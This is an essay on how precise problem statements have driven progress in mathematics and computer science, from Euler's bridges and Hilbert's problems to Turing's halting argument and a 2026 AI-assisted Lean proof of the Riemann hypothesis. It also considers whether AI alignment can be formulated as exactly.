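# Problem formulation as a driver of progress in mathematics and computer science, and what it implies for AI alignment

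## What it means to formulate a problem

A problem formulation is a statement of a problem exact enough that people who disagree about methods can agree on whether an answer is right. Some fields of mathematics and computer science took shape around such statements. David Hilbert's *Mathematical Problems* (1900) listed questions that occupied mathematicians for the next century. In 1948, Claude Shannon defined the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably, and engineers spent decades approaching it. Theoretical computer science has the P versus NP question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Cryptography has exact definitions of a secure cipher. AI alignment researchers, who want AI systems to pursue what people intend, have tried to state parts of their problem just as exactly. Whether this can work depends on what made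 the earlier statements useful.

In ordinary use, the word "problem" can mean an aim or a precise statement of that aim. The aim is what people informally wanted before anyone stated it precisely, such as secrecy, reliable communication or safe AI. A solution to the statement achieves the aim only to the extent that the statement captures it. That extent is called the statement's fit.

Finding a statement to prove is separate work from proving it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) divides mathematical research into six stages and separates proposing conjectures from proving them, checking the proofs and understanding why they work. The AI systems it describes do only the proving and checking. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston made a related complaint that the popular picture, in which mathematicians start from axioms and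 look for proofs of given propositions, does not explain where the questions come from.

### The bridges of Königsberg

Königsberg in Prussia, now Kaliningrad, lay on a river that split around an island, and seven bridges connected the island and the surrounding land. People wondered whether anyone could plan a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler, then working in St. Petersburg, learned of the puzzle from Carl Ehler, the mayor of Danzig, probably when Ehler visited on a diplomatic mission in 1734 or 1735, according to Kraft's *Das Problem der Königsberger Brücken*. Some people told Euler that the walk was impossible and others had doubts, but nobody would say that it could be done. Barnett's *Early Writings on Graph Theory* (2005) reprints most of an English translation of Euler's paper on the puzzle, with commentary.

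Euler first asked a more general question, whether one can determine if such a walk exists for any river, however it branches, and any number of bridges. He considered listing every possible route but rejected this because it was laborious for seven bridges and hopeless for many more. Instead, he changed how he wrote a walk down. He called the four areas of land A, B, C and D, with A for the island. A walk from A to B is written AB, and if it continues to D, it becomes ABD. Each crossing adds one letter, so a walk over seven bridges takes eight letters. The puzzle then becomes whether there is a string of eight letters in which each pair of letters appears side by side exactly as often as there are bridges between those two areas. This question no longer involves distances, street plans or the shape of the island.

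The rest is counting. Suppose three bridges lead to an area and the walker crosses each one once. If she starts there, she leaves, comes back and leaves again. If she starts elsewhere, she arrives, leaves and arrives again. Either way, the letter for that area occurs twice. With five bridges it occurs three times. In general, the letter for an area with an odd number k of bridges occurs (k + 1)/2 times. Five bridges lead to the island and three to each of the other areas, so the string must have 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 letters. It has room for only eight, so the walk does not exist.

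The same counting settles other maps. The letter for an area with an even number k of bridges must appear k/2 times, or once more if the walk starts there. Euler derived his rules from these counts. If more than two areas have an odd number of bridges, no walk exists. If exactly two do, the walk must start in one of them, and if none do, it can start anywhere. There can't be exactly one such area, because every bridge has two ends and so the bridge counts for all the areas add up to an even total. Euler tried the method on an invented map with fifteen bridges and six areas, found that the letters came to sixteen, one more than the number of bridges, as a walk requires, and wrote out a route.

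The puzzle about strings fits the puzzle about walking almost perfectly, because only the order of the crossings matters here. Such a close fit is rare, and it helps explain why Euler thought so little of the result. In letters translated in *Euler's Konigsberg Letters* (Sachs, Stiebitz and Wilson, 1988), he called the question banal, though worth attention because neither geometry nor algebra nor the art of counting was enough to solve it. He told Ehler that the solution had little to do with mathematics and that he did not see why anyone expected it from a mathematician in particular. The hard part was thinking to represent a walk as a string of letters, after which the solution required only addition.

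Euler's general theorem was less complete than his answer for Königsberg. He proved that a walk is impossible when more than two areas have an odd number of bridges. He also discussed the converse, that a walk exists in all other cases, but Sachs and colleagues point out that he did not prove it. Carl Hierholzer gave the first valid proof, published in 1873. The modern theorem also requires that the bridges connect all the areas, a condition Euler's rules leave out. Suppose two islands are joined by two bridges, and two other islands far away are joined by two more. Every area has an even number of bridges, but no walk crosses all four. Neither gap affects the answer for Königsberg, which needs only the half of the theorem that Euler proved.

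### When a statement organizes a field

Science News reports that Euler presented his solution to the St. Petersburg Academy on 26 August 1735 and that the academy printed it in 1741. Mathematicians now treat the paper as the beginning of graph theory, the study of points and the lines that join them, but very little followed for a long time. Kraft notes that Euler never returned to the subject. Almost a century later, Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote that mathematicians knew "very little more than nothing" about the "geometry of position", the branch of mathematics to which Euler had assigned the puzzle.

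An exact problem statement with a correct answer does not by itself create a field. Euler's work may not have created one partly because his rules solved every puzzle of that kind at once and left other people little to do. A problem statement organizes a field when people who have never met work on linked questions, agree on what would count as an answer, and build on one another's partial results. A partial result is a proved weaker version, a special case, or a link to another problem.

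The four-colour problem, also from graph theory, did this on a small scale. In 1852 Augustus De Morgan wrote to William Rowan Hamilton asking whether four colours are enough to colour every flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Eleven years later Percy Heawood found an error in it, but he used part of the argument to show that five colours always suffice. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on Kempe's method when they proved with a computer in 1976 that four are enough. The tools changed a great deal over those 124 years, but an answer still had to be either a proof that four colours suffice or a map that needs five.

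### Definitions that come late

The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that mathematicians mostly do the mathematics first and define their terms afterwards. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) argued this through an imaginary classroom whose debates follow the real history of another of Euler's discoveries. The conjecture is that every polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

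The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. If we treat the surface as thin rubber, we can cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. We then draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. Next we remove the triangles one by one, in an order that keeps V − E + F unchanged, until one triangle is left. For that triangle, V − E + F is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Adding back the face we cut out makes the total 2.

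Then a pupil produces a cube with a cubical hole inside it, for which the sum is 4. Another pupil, Delta, answers that this is not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and this is two surfaces. The class replies with two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which make a single surface with a sum of 3, and Delta adds a clause to rule those out. A picture frame gives 0, and he adds another clause. Lakatos called this monster-barring. One exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2, which would end the dispute and leave nothing to investigate. A footnote traces this idea to an 1860 book by R. Baltzer.

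Lakatos's own remedy was to go back to the proof and find the step that the counterexample breaks. The hollow cube and the picture frame break the stretching step, because neither surface can be stretched flat after one face is removed. The hidden assumption that a surface can be stretched this way then becomes an explicit condition of the theorem. The result is a new concept, the polyhedra that one could inflate into a sphere, and Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, remarks that this class did turn out to be worth distinguishing. Lakatos found the same pattern in the 1840s, when Philipp Seidel examined Cauchy's supposed proof that a limit of continuous functions is continuous and extracted from it the concept of uniform convergence, in which the functions approach their limit at a common rate everywhere. On Lakatos's view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's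 *Imre Lakatos* (2016), watertight deductions from well-defined premises are the perhaps temporary end-points of a long debate.

Corfield doubts that the method describes mathematics as a whole. He asks what mathematicians were doing before the 1840s, if that is when they discovered it. Lakatos also didn't explain how concepts change once a theory has axioms. His own footnotes complicate the moral too. Around 1639 René Descartes had written down two facts about polyhedra which together give the formula, but he never combined them, because he was still thinking in terms of angles and faces. Euler found the formula by inventing the concept of an edge. His definition of "polyhedron" was loose, and it took a century of counterexamples to tighten it. But those counterexamples were convincing only because anyone could count V, E and F and see that the total was wrong. It seems that a statement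 can begin with a vague term, provided that some other part is exact enough to be shown wrong.

### Six questions for a formulation

The bridges and the polyhedra suggest what to ask of any attempt to state a problem precisely.

1. *Can others tell whether a proposed answer is right?* Anyone can add up the letters for Königsberg. Appel and Haken's proof depended on computer work that no reader could go through by hand, and in 2005 Barnett could still write that many mathematicians did not accept it. A computer-checked proof, written in a formal language such as Lean so that a program can verify every step, removes most doubts of this sort.

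2. *Does an answer deliver the aim?* The fit can fail even in pure mathematics. Problem 728 on the list of open questions left by Paul Erdős, about when one product of factorials divides another, has an ambiguous original wording. An AI system's affirmative answer, according to *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026), settles a strengthened version that is read as the question Erdős intended. That reading is a judgement about what he wanted, and no proof can check it. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, adds that mathematicians look for understanding as well as true statements, so a proof that nobody can follow may answer the question and leave part of the aim unmet.

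3. *Was there enough earlier practice, with examples and failures, to state the problem well?* By the time Euler heard of the bridges, nobody was claiming that the walk could be done, which made it natural to ask first whether it was possible at all. The hollow cube came from practice of another kind. Simon Lhuilier noticed it in a friend's mineral collection, where some crystals had other crystals inside them.

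4. *Are there partial results that add up?* Heawood's five colours are one example. Another is a reduction, a method that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first. Failed attempts may teach people something, but unless they leave results behind, the next person starts from the beginning.

5. *If the statement is flawed or unattainable, can someone show that, and repair it?* Euler's answer was an impossibility result, a proof that no solution of the stated kind exists, and he noted a version that does work: if the walker crosses every bridge twice, each area has an even number and the walk is possible. A repair has to leave something to prove, and Baltzer's definition did not.

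6. *Were there people with the skill and the motive to work on it?* Euler had skill to spare and hardly any motive. Hilbert had this in mind when he asked that a problem be clear, and hard enough to entice without being out of reach.

### AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including when people cannot check the systems' work directly. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we should be quite sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. The phrase "AI alignment" dates from around 2016, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three things that researchers now mean by it: that a system reliably does its task, that it does not worsen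 harmful trends in society, and that a very capable system does not pursue goals of its own and take control. These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer factual errors serves the first, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more capable. One reason people ask whether the problem has a good statement yet is that so much depends on solving it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a passage that Großmann cites, wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", but without an agreed statement of the problem, nobody could say when that had happened. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that alignment takes more than systems that behave well in isolated settings, so good behaviour in tests would not settle the question. Großmann thinks that alignment is not well defined,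 because human intentions and values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time, partly under the influence of AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) counts the emphasis on mathematical formulation among the field's limitations.

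## Hilbert's list of 1900

On the morning of 8 August 1900, David Hilbert told an audience at the Sorbonne in Paris which problems he thought mathematicians should work on next. He was 38 and, according to the historian Jeremy Gray, the leading mathematician in Germany. His friend Hermann Minkowski had encouraged him to look into the future, because people might still be talking about such a speech decades later. Hilbert was speaking at the second International Congress of Mathematicians, but he did not give one of its main lectures. *A Sideways Look at Hilbert’s Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (Grattan-Guinness, 2000) reports that he spoke in the section on bibliography and history and wrote the paper too late for the congress programme. He had time for ten problems in the talk. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences soon printed the full text, which had 23.

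### What Hilbert wanted from a problem

Hilbert began by describing what makes a problem good, and put clarity first. An old French mathematician had held that a theory is complete only when you can explain it to the first person you meet in the street, and Hilbert demanded this even more of a problem. He also wanted a problem to be hard enough to attract people, but not so inaccessible that their efforts are futile. He required a solution to take a finite number of steps from a finite number of exactly formulated hypotheses. He did not think that anyone could reliably judge a problem's value in advance, because it depends on what science gains from working on the problem.

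Fermat's Last Theorem was one of Hilbert's main examples. Pierre de Fermat had asserted that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Hilbert called the problem "very special and apparently unimportant", but praised it for what Ernst Kummer had invented while trying to solve it.

Kummer's difficulty was with factorization. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so 6 is only 2 × 3. To work on Fermat's equation, it helps to factor xⁿ + yⁿ completely, but this requires a larger system of numbers, where unique factorization can fail. For example, among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of the four factors breaks down further. Kummer restored uniqueness in the systems he needed by introducing "ideal numbers", extra factors from outside the system. In the example, each of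 the four factors splits into two ideal ones, and the two ways of writing 6 are the same ideal factors grouped differently. Kummer never proved Fermat's theorem in full, but Richard Dedekind and Leopold Kronecker extended his idea to every system of algebraic numbers, and by 1900 Hilbert could place it at the centre of number theory.

Hilbert also thought that people who were stuck on a problem had usually skipped an easier one and should solve that first. They might instead be looking for something that does not exist, in which case he considered a proof of impossibility a fully satisfactory solution. He pointed out that physicists had found the conservation of energy by asking what must be true of nature if perpetual motion is impossible.

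### Solids, infinite sets and physics

The problems on the list vary widely in precision. One of the most exact is the third, about volume. In the plane, you can cut any polygon into finitely many pieces and rearrange them into any other polygon of the same area, so the theory of polygon area needs no infinite process. The known proofs that two tetrahedra with equal bases and equal heights have the same volume all used one. Hilbert suspected that this was unavoidable, and asked for two such tetrahedra that cannot be cut into finitely many matching pieces.

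Hilbert's student Max Dehn solved the problem almost at once. The modern form of his proof assigns every solid a total that stays the same when the solid is cut into pieces. To compute it, we multiply the length of each edge by a number that depends on the angle between the two faces meeting there, then add the results. We choose these numbers so that the number for a sum of two angles is the sum of their numbers, and the number for 180° is 0. If a cut splits an edge's length or its angle, the contributions of the parts add up to the original contribution. If a cut creates new edges, the angles around each new edge add up to 180° on the surface of the solid or 360° inside it, so their contributions add up to 0.

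Every angle in a cube is 90°, which must also get the number 0, so a cube's total is 0. The angle in a regular tetrahedron is about 70.5° and is not a rational multiple of 180°, so we are free to give it a number other than 0. The tetrahedron's total then isn't 0, so it can't be cut up and reassembled into a cube. We can also build a prism from the regular tetrahedron and two others, where the first and second have equal bases and heights, and so do the second and third. If tetrahedra with equal bases and heights always had matching pieces, all three would have the same total, which would have to be 0 because a prism's total is 0. The regular tetrahedron's total isn't 0, so at least one of the two pairs doesn't have matching pieces, and that is the pair Hilbert asked for.

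The first problem on the list, the continuum hypothesis, looks just as definite. In the 1870s Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. The hypothesis is that no infinite set has a size in between. Around 1940 Kurt Gödel proved that the usual axioms of set theory cannot refute it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen proved that they cannot establish it either. Gray writes that Cohen settled the problem, which agrees with Hilbert's view of impossibility proofs. The Simons Foundation's *Hilbert’s 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026) presents the matter as less settled. Gödel believed the hypothesis was false and looked for further axioms that would show it, and David Aspero and Ralf Schindler were due to present work on this search at the 2026 congress.

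This disagreement goes back to a gap in the original question. Hilbert required exactly formulated hypotheses, but set theory had no agreed axioms in 1900, and Ernst Zermelo published the first system only in 1908. Nobody yet had reason to separate whether the continuum hypothesis is true from whether it follows from the axioms. Cohen answered the second question, and people who care about the first are still working on it.

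It is hard to say what the sixth problem asked. Hilbert wanted axioms for probability, mechanics and the other branches of physics, which did not yet include relativity or quantum theory. Gray calls this a programme of research, and Grattan-Guinness says it is not a proper problem. Grattan-Guinness also thinks Hilbert did not know the physics well in 1900. Most of Hilbert's references were to mechanics, and he left out electromagnetism, a major research area that a Göttingen colleague had surveyed the year before.

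Even so, the sixth problem led to two exact pieces of work. In 1933 Andrey Kolmogorov gave axioms for probability. Every event has a probability of at least 0, the probability that something happens is 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. People who disagree about what probability means can still agree on whether a theorem follows from these rules. The other piece concerns fluids. Hilbert wanted to start from Newton's laws, which describe how individual particles move and collide, and rigorously derive the equations engineers use for the flow of a fluid as a whole. According to the Simons Foundation, Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma have now completed that derivation. Most of physics remains, and no one could say what would finish the sixth problem.

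### Vague for a purpose

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute published the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with $1 million for each solution. Their statements leave no loopholes, because with that much money at stake nobody wants to argue about what counts as a solution. According to the Simons Foundation article, Hilbert's list "could almost seem amateurish" by comparison. Gray says there that if he were Hilbert's lawyer, he would argue that the unclear problems are "vague for a purpose", since they leave later mathematicians room to decide what the question should be.

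The history of the twelfth problem supports him. Hilbert based it on Kronecker's hope of describing certain number systems, and Gray calls Hilbert's wording misleading. Teiji Takagi still proved a crucial generalization in 1920. Emil Artin came across Takagi's work almost by accident in 1923, and Artin's subsequent work allowed Helmut Hasse to solve the ninth problem in 1927. A prize committee that had to follow Hilbert's wording might not have known how to judge Takagi's result.

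The twenty-third problem, which is simply to develop the calculus of variations further, is harder to defend. Grattan-Guinness asks why Hilbert did not urge the same for every branch of mathematics. Where vagueness did help, as with probability, someone still had to replace the vague request with an exact one before anyone could prove anything. Gray's defence works best for subjects that people in 1900 understood too poorly to ask exact questions about.

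An exact question can also lead to little further work. Part of the fifth problem was whether a continuous group of transformations, such as the rotations of a sphere, is automatically smooth. Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin settled this in 1952. Jean-Pierre Serre, who had wanted to solve it as a young man, said later that their solution "all but killed the problem". He could think of one remaining question, which was hard and had no application he could see. But Grattan-Guinness notes that Hilbert also posed a broader version, which is still far from a general answer.

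### How much the list caused

Hilbert's speech made little impression. The organizers had expected about 1,000 people at the congress, but 250 came. Charlotte Angas Scott, who reported on it for the American Mathematical Society, described "a rather desultory discussion" afterward. Giuseppe Peano said that his colleagues had already more or less solved the second problem, on the consistency of arithmetic, and Rudolf Mehmke made a point about numerical methods. Two weeks later Hilbert wrote to a friend about the congress and did not mention his lecture. When a German journal summarized the printed version, the reviewer accidentally left out three of the problems. There seems to be no record of what Henri Poincaré, the other great mathematician of the day, thought of the published list.

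The list gained its reputation later, partly because of Hilbert's position at Göttingen, which had the world's leading mathematics department. "So, it's not just the problems, it's the place and the person," Gray told the Simons Foundation. Hermann Weyl, one of Hilbert's students, said that solving a problem from the list admitted a mathematician to the "honours class". Serge Bernstein travelled from Paris to Göttingen in 1904 to present his solution to the nineteenth problem, and Gray says that Ludwig Bieberbach, who solved part of the eighteenth in 1908, wanted the fame. These cases are the best evidence that the list changed what mathematicians did. However, most of Hilbert's own students did not work on its problems.

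Hilbert's introduction gives Fermat's theorem and the three-body problem (how three bodies move under one another's gravity) as models of a good problem, but his list includes neither. Grattan-Guinness points out that it also omits numerical mathematics and most uses of probability. He excuses the absence of matrix theory, mathematical statistics and mathematical logic, because a huge German encyclopedia of mathematics from the same years had no general articles on matrices or logic either. He is more surprised that the list has nothing on what became functional analysis, the study of whole collections of functions, since Hilbert was working hard in that area within a few years. Otto Blumenthal, Hilbert's first doctoral student, later wrote that few of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research.

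All of those subjects grew large without a place on the list, so a field clearly doesn't need one to grow. Grattan-Guinness suspects that the list's glamour distorted priorities somewhat. We can't know how mathematics would have developed without the list, so I would conclude only that it brought prestige and some talented people to questions that mostly existed already, and that it worked best in number theory, which Hilbert knew best.

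### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of those older questions is the Riemann hypothesis, which is part of the eighth problem and is also one of the Millennium problems. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln x for every x from 2 to a million therefore gives an estimate of the number of primes up to a million. The estimate is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of about 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to n is never much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

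Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum does not converge. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave's height grows like n raised to the real part of the zero. These zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so if one lies to the left of the line, another lies to the right and makes the error larger. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the line, which would make the error as small as possible.

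Before anyone could prove this statement, mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). There were also weaker versions to prove. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but found a new result about the zeta function. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an AI proof that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line. This limits the error to roughly n^(7/8), and he thinks it already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have.

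On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he published a four-page note and a library of Lean code, but no paper. The library has about 17 million lines. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a large family of related functions.

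Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) logged that all 175,187 modules of the library compiled without errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the other checks. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already had a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved, assuming only set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

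The exact statement mattered because other people had written it down in advance, so nobody had to read Alpöge's argument to know that he had answered the right question. For comparison, on the same day the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people, using AI models, had found problems in the draft.

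### Answers without understanding

Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have very little idea why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked that day's AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last, behind two on the equations of fluids. On a first look, the proof seemed to rely on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to the study of symmetry. He expected digestion to take some time, though mathematicians could at least ask the human author. Aaronson expects it to take years, and thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

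The argument over whether this matters had started two months earlier. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026), who signed it along with Yu Deng, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists wrote that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warned that the mass production of answers "could destroy fertile ground". More than 7,000 people signed within a week.

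A week before the declaration, Tao (2026) had given the example of the Millennium problem on whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, so a proof either way would change little in practice. The problem was valuable for what people would learn by solving it, and Tao feared that an AI solution could spoil it as a source of further advances.

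William Thurston had seen something like this happen without machines. Boston Review describes his essay on proof and progress as the classic statement of the view that mathematicians seek understanding. In it, he recalled his early work on foliations, a way of slicing a space into layers, where he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and advisers were telling students to stay away because Thurston was cleaning it out. He did not think the subject was exhausted. He concluded that he had given people answers when they wanted to understand, and in his later work he tried much harder to explain how he thought. He also thought the unease about Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem came less from doubt about the theorem than from a desire for a proof people could understand.

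Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's theorem by writing down the cubes and taking differences between neighbours, then differences of those differences. He discovered that repeating this for nth powers always leads to a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This got him no closer to proving Fermat's theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he later studied it. Yet Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, objects to the signatories' ranking. He says that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others want to understand in order to solve problems, and he did not want to tell the second group, to which he belongs, that their temperament is wrong. He and the signatories disagree about the aim, and someone who mainly wanted to know whether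 Riemann was right gets everything they wanted from Alpöge's proof.

Other critics doubt that the loss is as new or as large as the medallists fear. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, so they can build on machine-checked ones too. The Riemann hypothesis supports his point, since the theorems that assumed it now hold without anyone having to understand its proof. But those theorems use only the hypothesis itself. Kummer's ideal numbers were useful for problems unrelated to Fermat's Last Theorem, and someone will have to find the ideas in the Riemann proof before it can be useful in that way. Hilbert expected rigorous proofs to be simpler and easier to grasp than loose ones, but this one is as rigorous as any proof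 has been and very far from simple.

Whether anyone does that work depends partly on how it is rewarded. M. Levent Doğan, the other critic in *Proofs and Prompts*, agrees with the medallists about understanding but notes that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for producing theorems. In an interview with the Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao said that engineers and physicists will not dig through research papers, so a result has to reach the textbooks before it is useful to them. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that a new proof has traditionally received. Bessis would presumably want some of that credit to go to the people who find the right statements. In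 *The fall of the theorem economy*, he recalls a theorem of his own that was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the definitions that made it easy to express.

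## The decision problem and the definition of an algorithm

In 1900, Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a process that determines, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients for which we want whole-number solutions. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, but x² + y² = 3 has no solution. Nobody had defined the word "process", although the problem looked exact at the time.

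Half of such a process is easy. We can try all the combinations of small whole numbers, then larger ones, and so on. If the equation has a solution, we will eventually find it, but if it doesn't, we will search forever without learning that. If someone had found a process that also handled equations without solutions, other mathematicians could have followed its steps and checked the proof that it worked, without agreeing on what "process" means in general. But proving that no process works requires a definition, because the proof has to cover every possible process, including the ones nobody has thought of.

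### The main problem of logic

In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed a more general version, the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), which they called the main problem of mathematical logic. They asked for a method to decide whether a formula of first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "there is", is valid, meaning true whatever its symbols stand for. For example, "everything either has property F or lacks it" is valid, but "something has property F" is not.

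A mathematician who fails to prove a statement from some axioms doesn't know whether no proof exists or she missed it. "These axioms imply this statement" is itself a formula of logic, so she could find out with a method for deciding whether a formula is valid. She could also use the method to check whether the axioms contradict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* reports that Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann compared such a method to the philosophers' stone and imagined mathematicians delegating their proofs to "mathematical laborers".

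Logicians already had methods for parts of the problem. For formulas built only from whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", you can try every combination of true and false. Leopold Löwenheim had a method for formulas about properties of single objects, such as "x is iron", but not for formulas about relations, such as "x is less than y". None of this work required a definition of "method", because readers could see what the methods were. John von Neumann suspected that there was no general method, but wrote in 1927 that there was "no clue whatsoever" how to prove this. Hilbert had accepted in 1900 that an impossibility proof can solve a problem, but he does not seem to have expected one here.

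### Turing's machines

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently supplied the missing definition in 1936. Church proposed that the functions a person can calculate by rote are the recursive functions. Roughly, these are the functions you can build from "add one" by using one function's output as another's input, defining each value from the one before, and searching for the first number that meets a condition. For example, repeating "add one" gives addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication.

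Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described an imaginary machine instead. It has a tape of squares, as long as it needs, and each square is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. A fixed table gives its next move for every combination of state and scanned symbol: what to write or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a blank square after each digit:

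| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | Move right | 3 |
| 3 | Print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | Move right | 1 |

A table like this is a finite piece of text, so we can write it on the tape of another machine. Turing designed a universal machine that reads the table of any machine from its tape and carries out that machine's moves.

This ability to take descriptions of machines as input also makes an impossibility proof possible. The usual modern version is about halting. Suppose there is a machine H that takes the description of any machine, together with an input, and always reports correctly whether that machine would eventually stop on that input. We can then build a machine D that works as follows:

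1. D takes the description of some machine M.
2. It uses H to find out whether M would stop if its input were its own description.
3. If H reports that M would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that M would run forever, D stops.

When D is given its own description, D loops forever if H reports that D stops, and stops if H reports that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

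Turing's own proof was about machines that go on printing digits forever. He supposed that a test could identify them, and used it to design a machine that goes through all machines in order, finds the nth one that passes, works out that machine's nth digit and prints it. Each step is finite, so the new machine prints digits forever and passes the test too. When it reaches itself on the list, it has to repeat all its work up to that point to find its own next digit, which brings it back to the same instruction. It never prints another digit, so the test was wrong about it. Turing knew a shorter proof by contradiction but worried that it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

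He then connected machines to logic with a reduction. He showed that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. For each machine, he wrote a logical formula that is provable exactly when that machine ever prints a 0. A method for solving the Entscheidungsproblem would therefore also determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which no machine can do. Church had published the same negative result a few months earlier, in a paper of barely two pages.

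### A definition that nobody can prove correct

These proofs are about Turing machines and recursive functions, but Hilbert had asked about methods that people could follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes such a method as a finite list of exact instructions that produces its result in a finite number of steps and that a person can carry out with pencil and paper, without any insight. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every such method. The converse is easy, since a person can work through a machine's table by hand. But "without any insight" is not a mathematical term, so no one can prove the thesis the way Turing proved his theorems. Turing admitted that all arguments for it are bound to be "appeals to intuition". The logician Emil Post objected when Church presented his version as a definition, because Post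 thought it was a working hypothesis that people needed to keep testing.

One reason to believe the hypothesis is that very different definitions agree. Turing proved that his machines compute the same functions as Church's definition covers, and later definitions by Post, Andrey Markov and others also led to those functions. However, Georg Kreisel pointed out that the definitions could all share the same systematic error.

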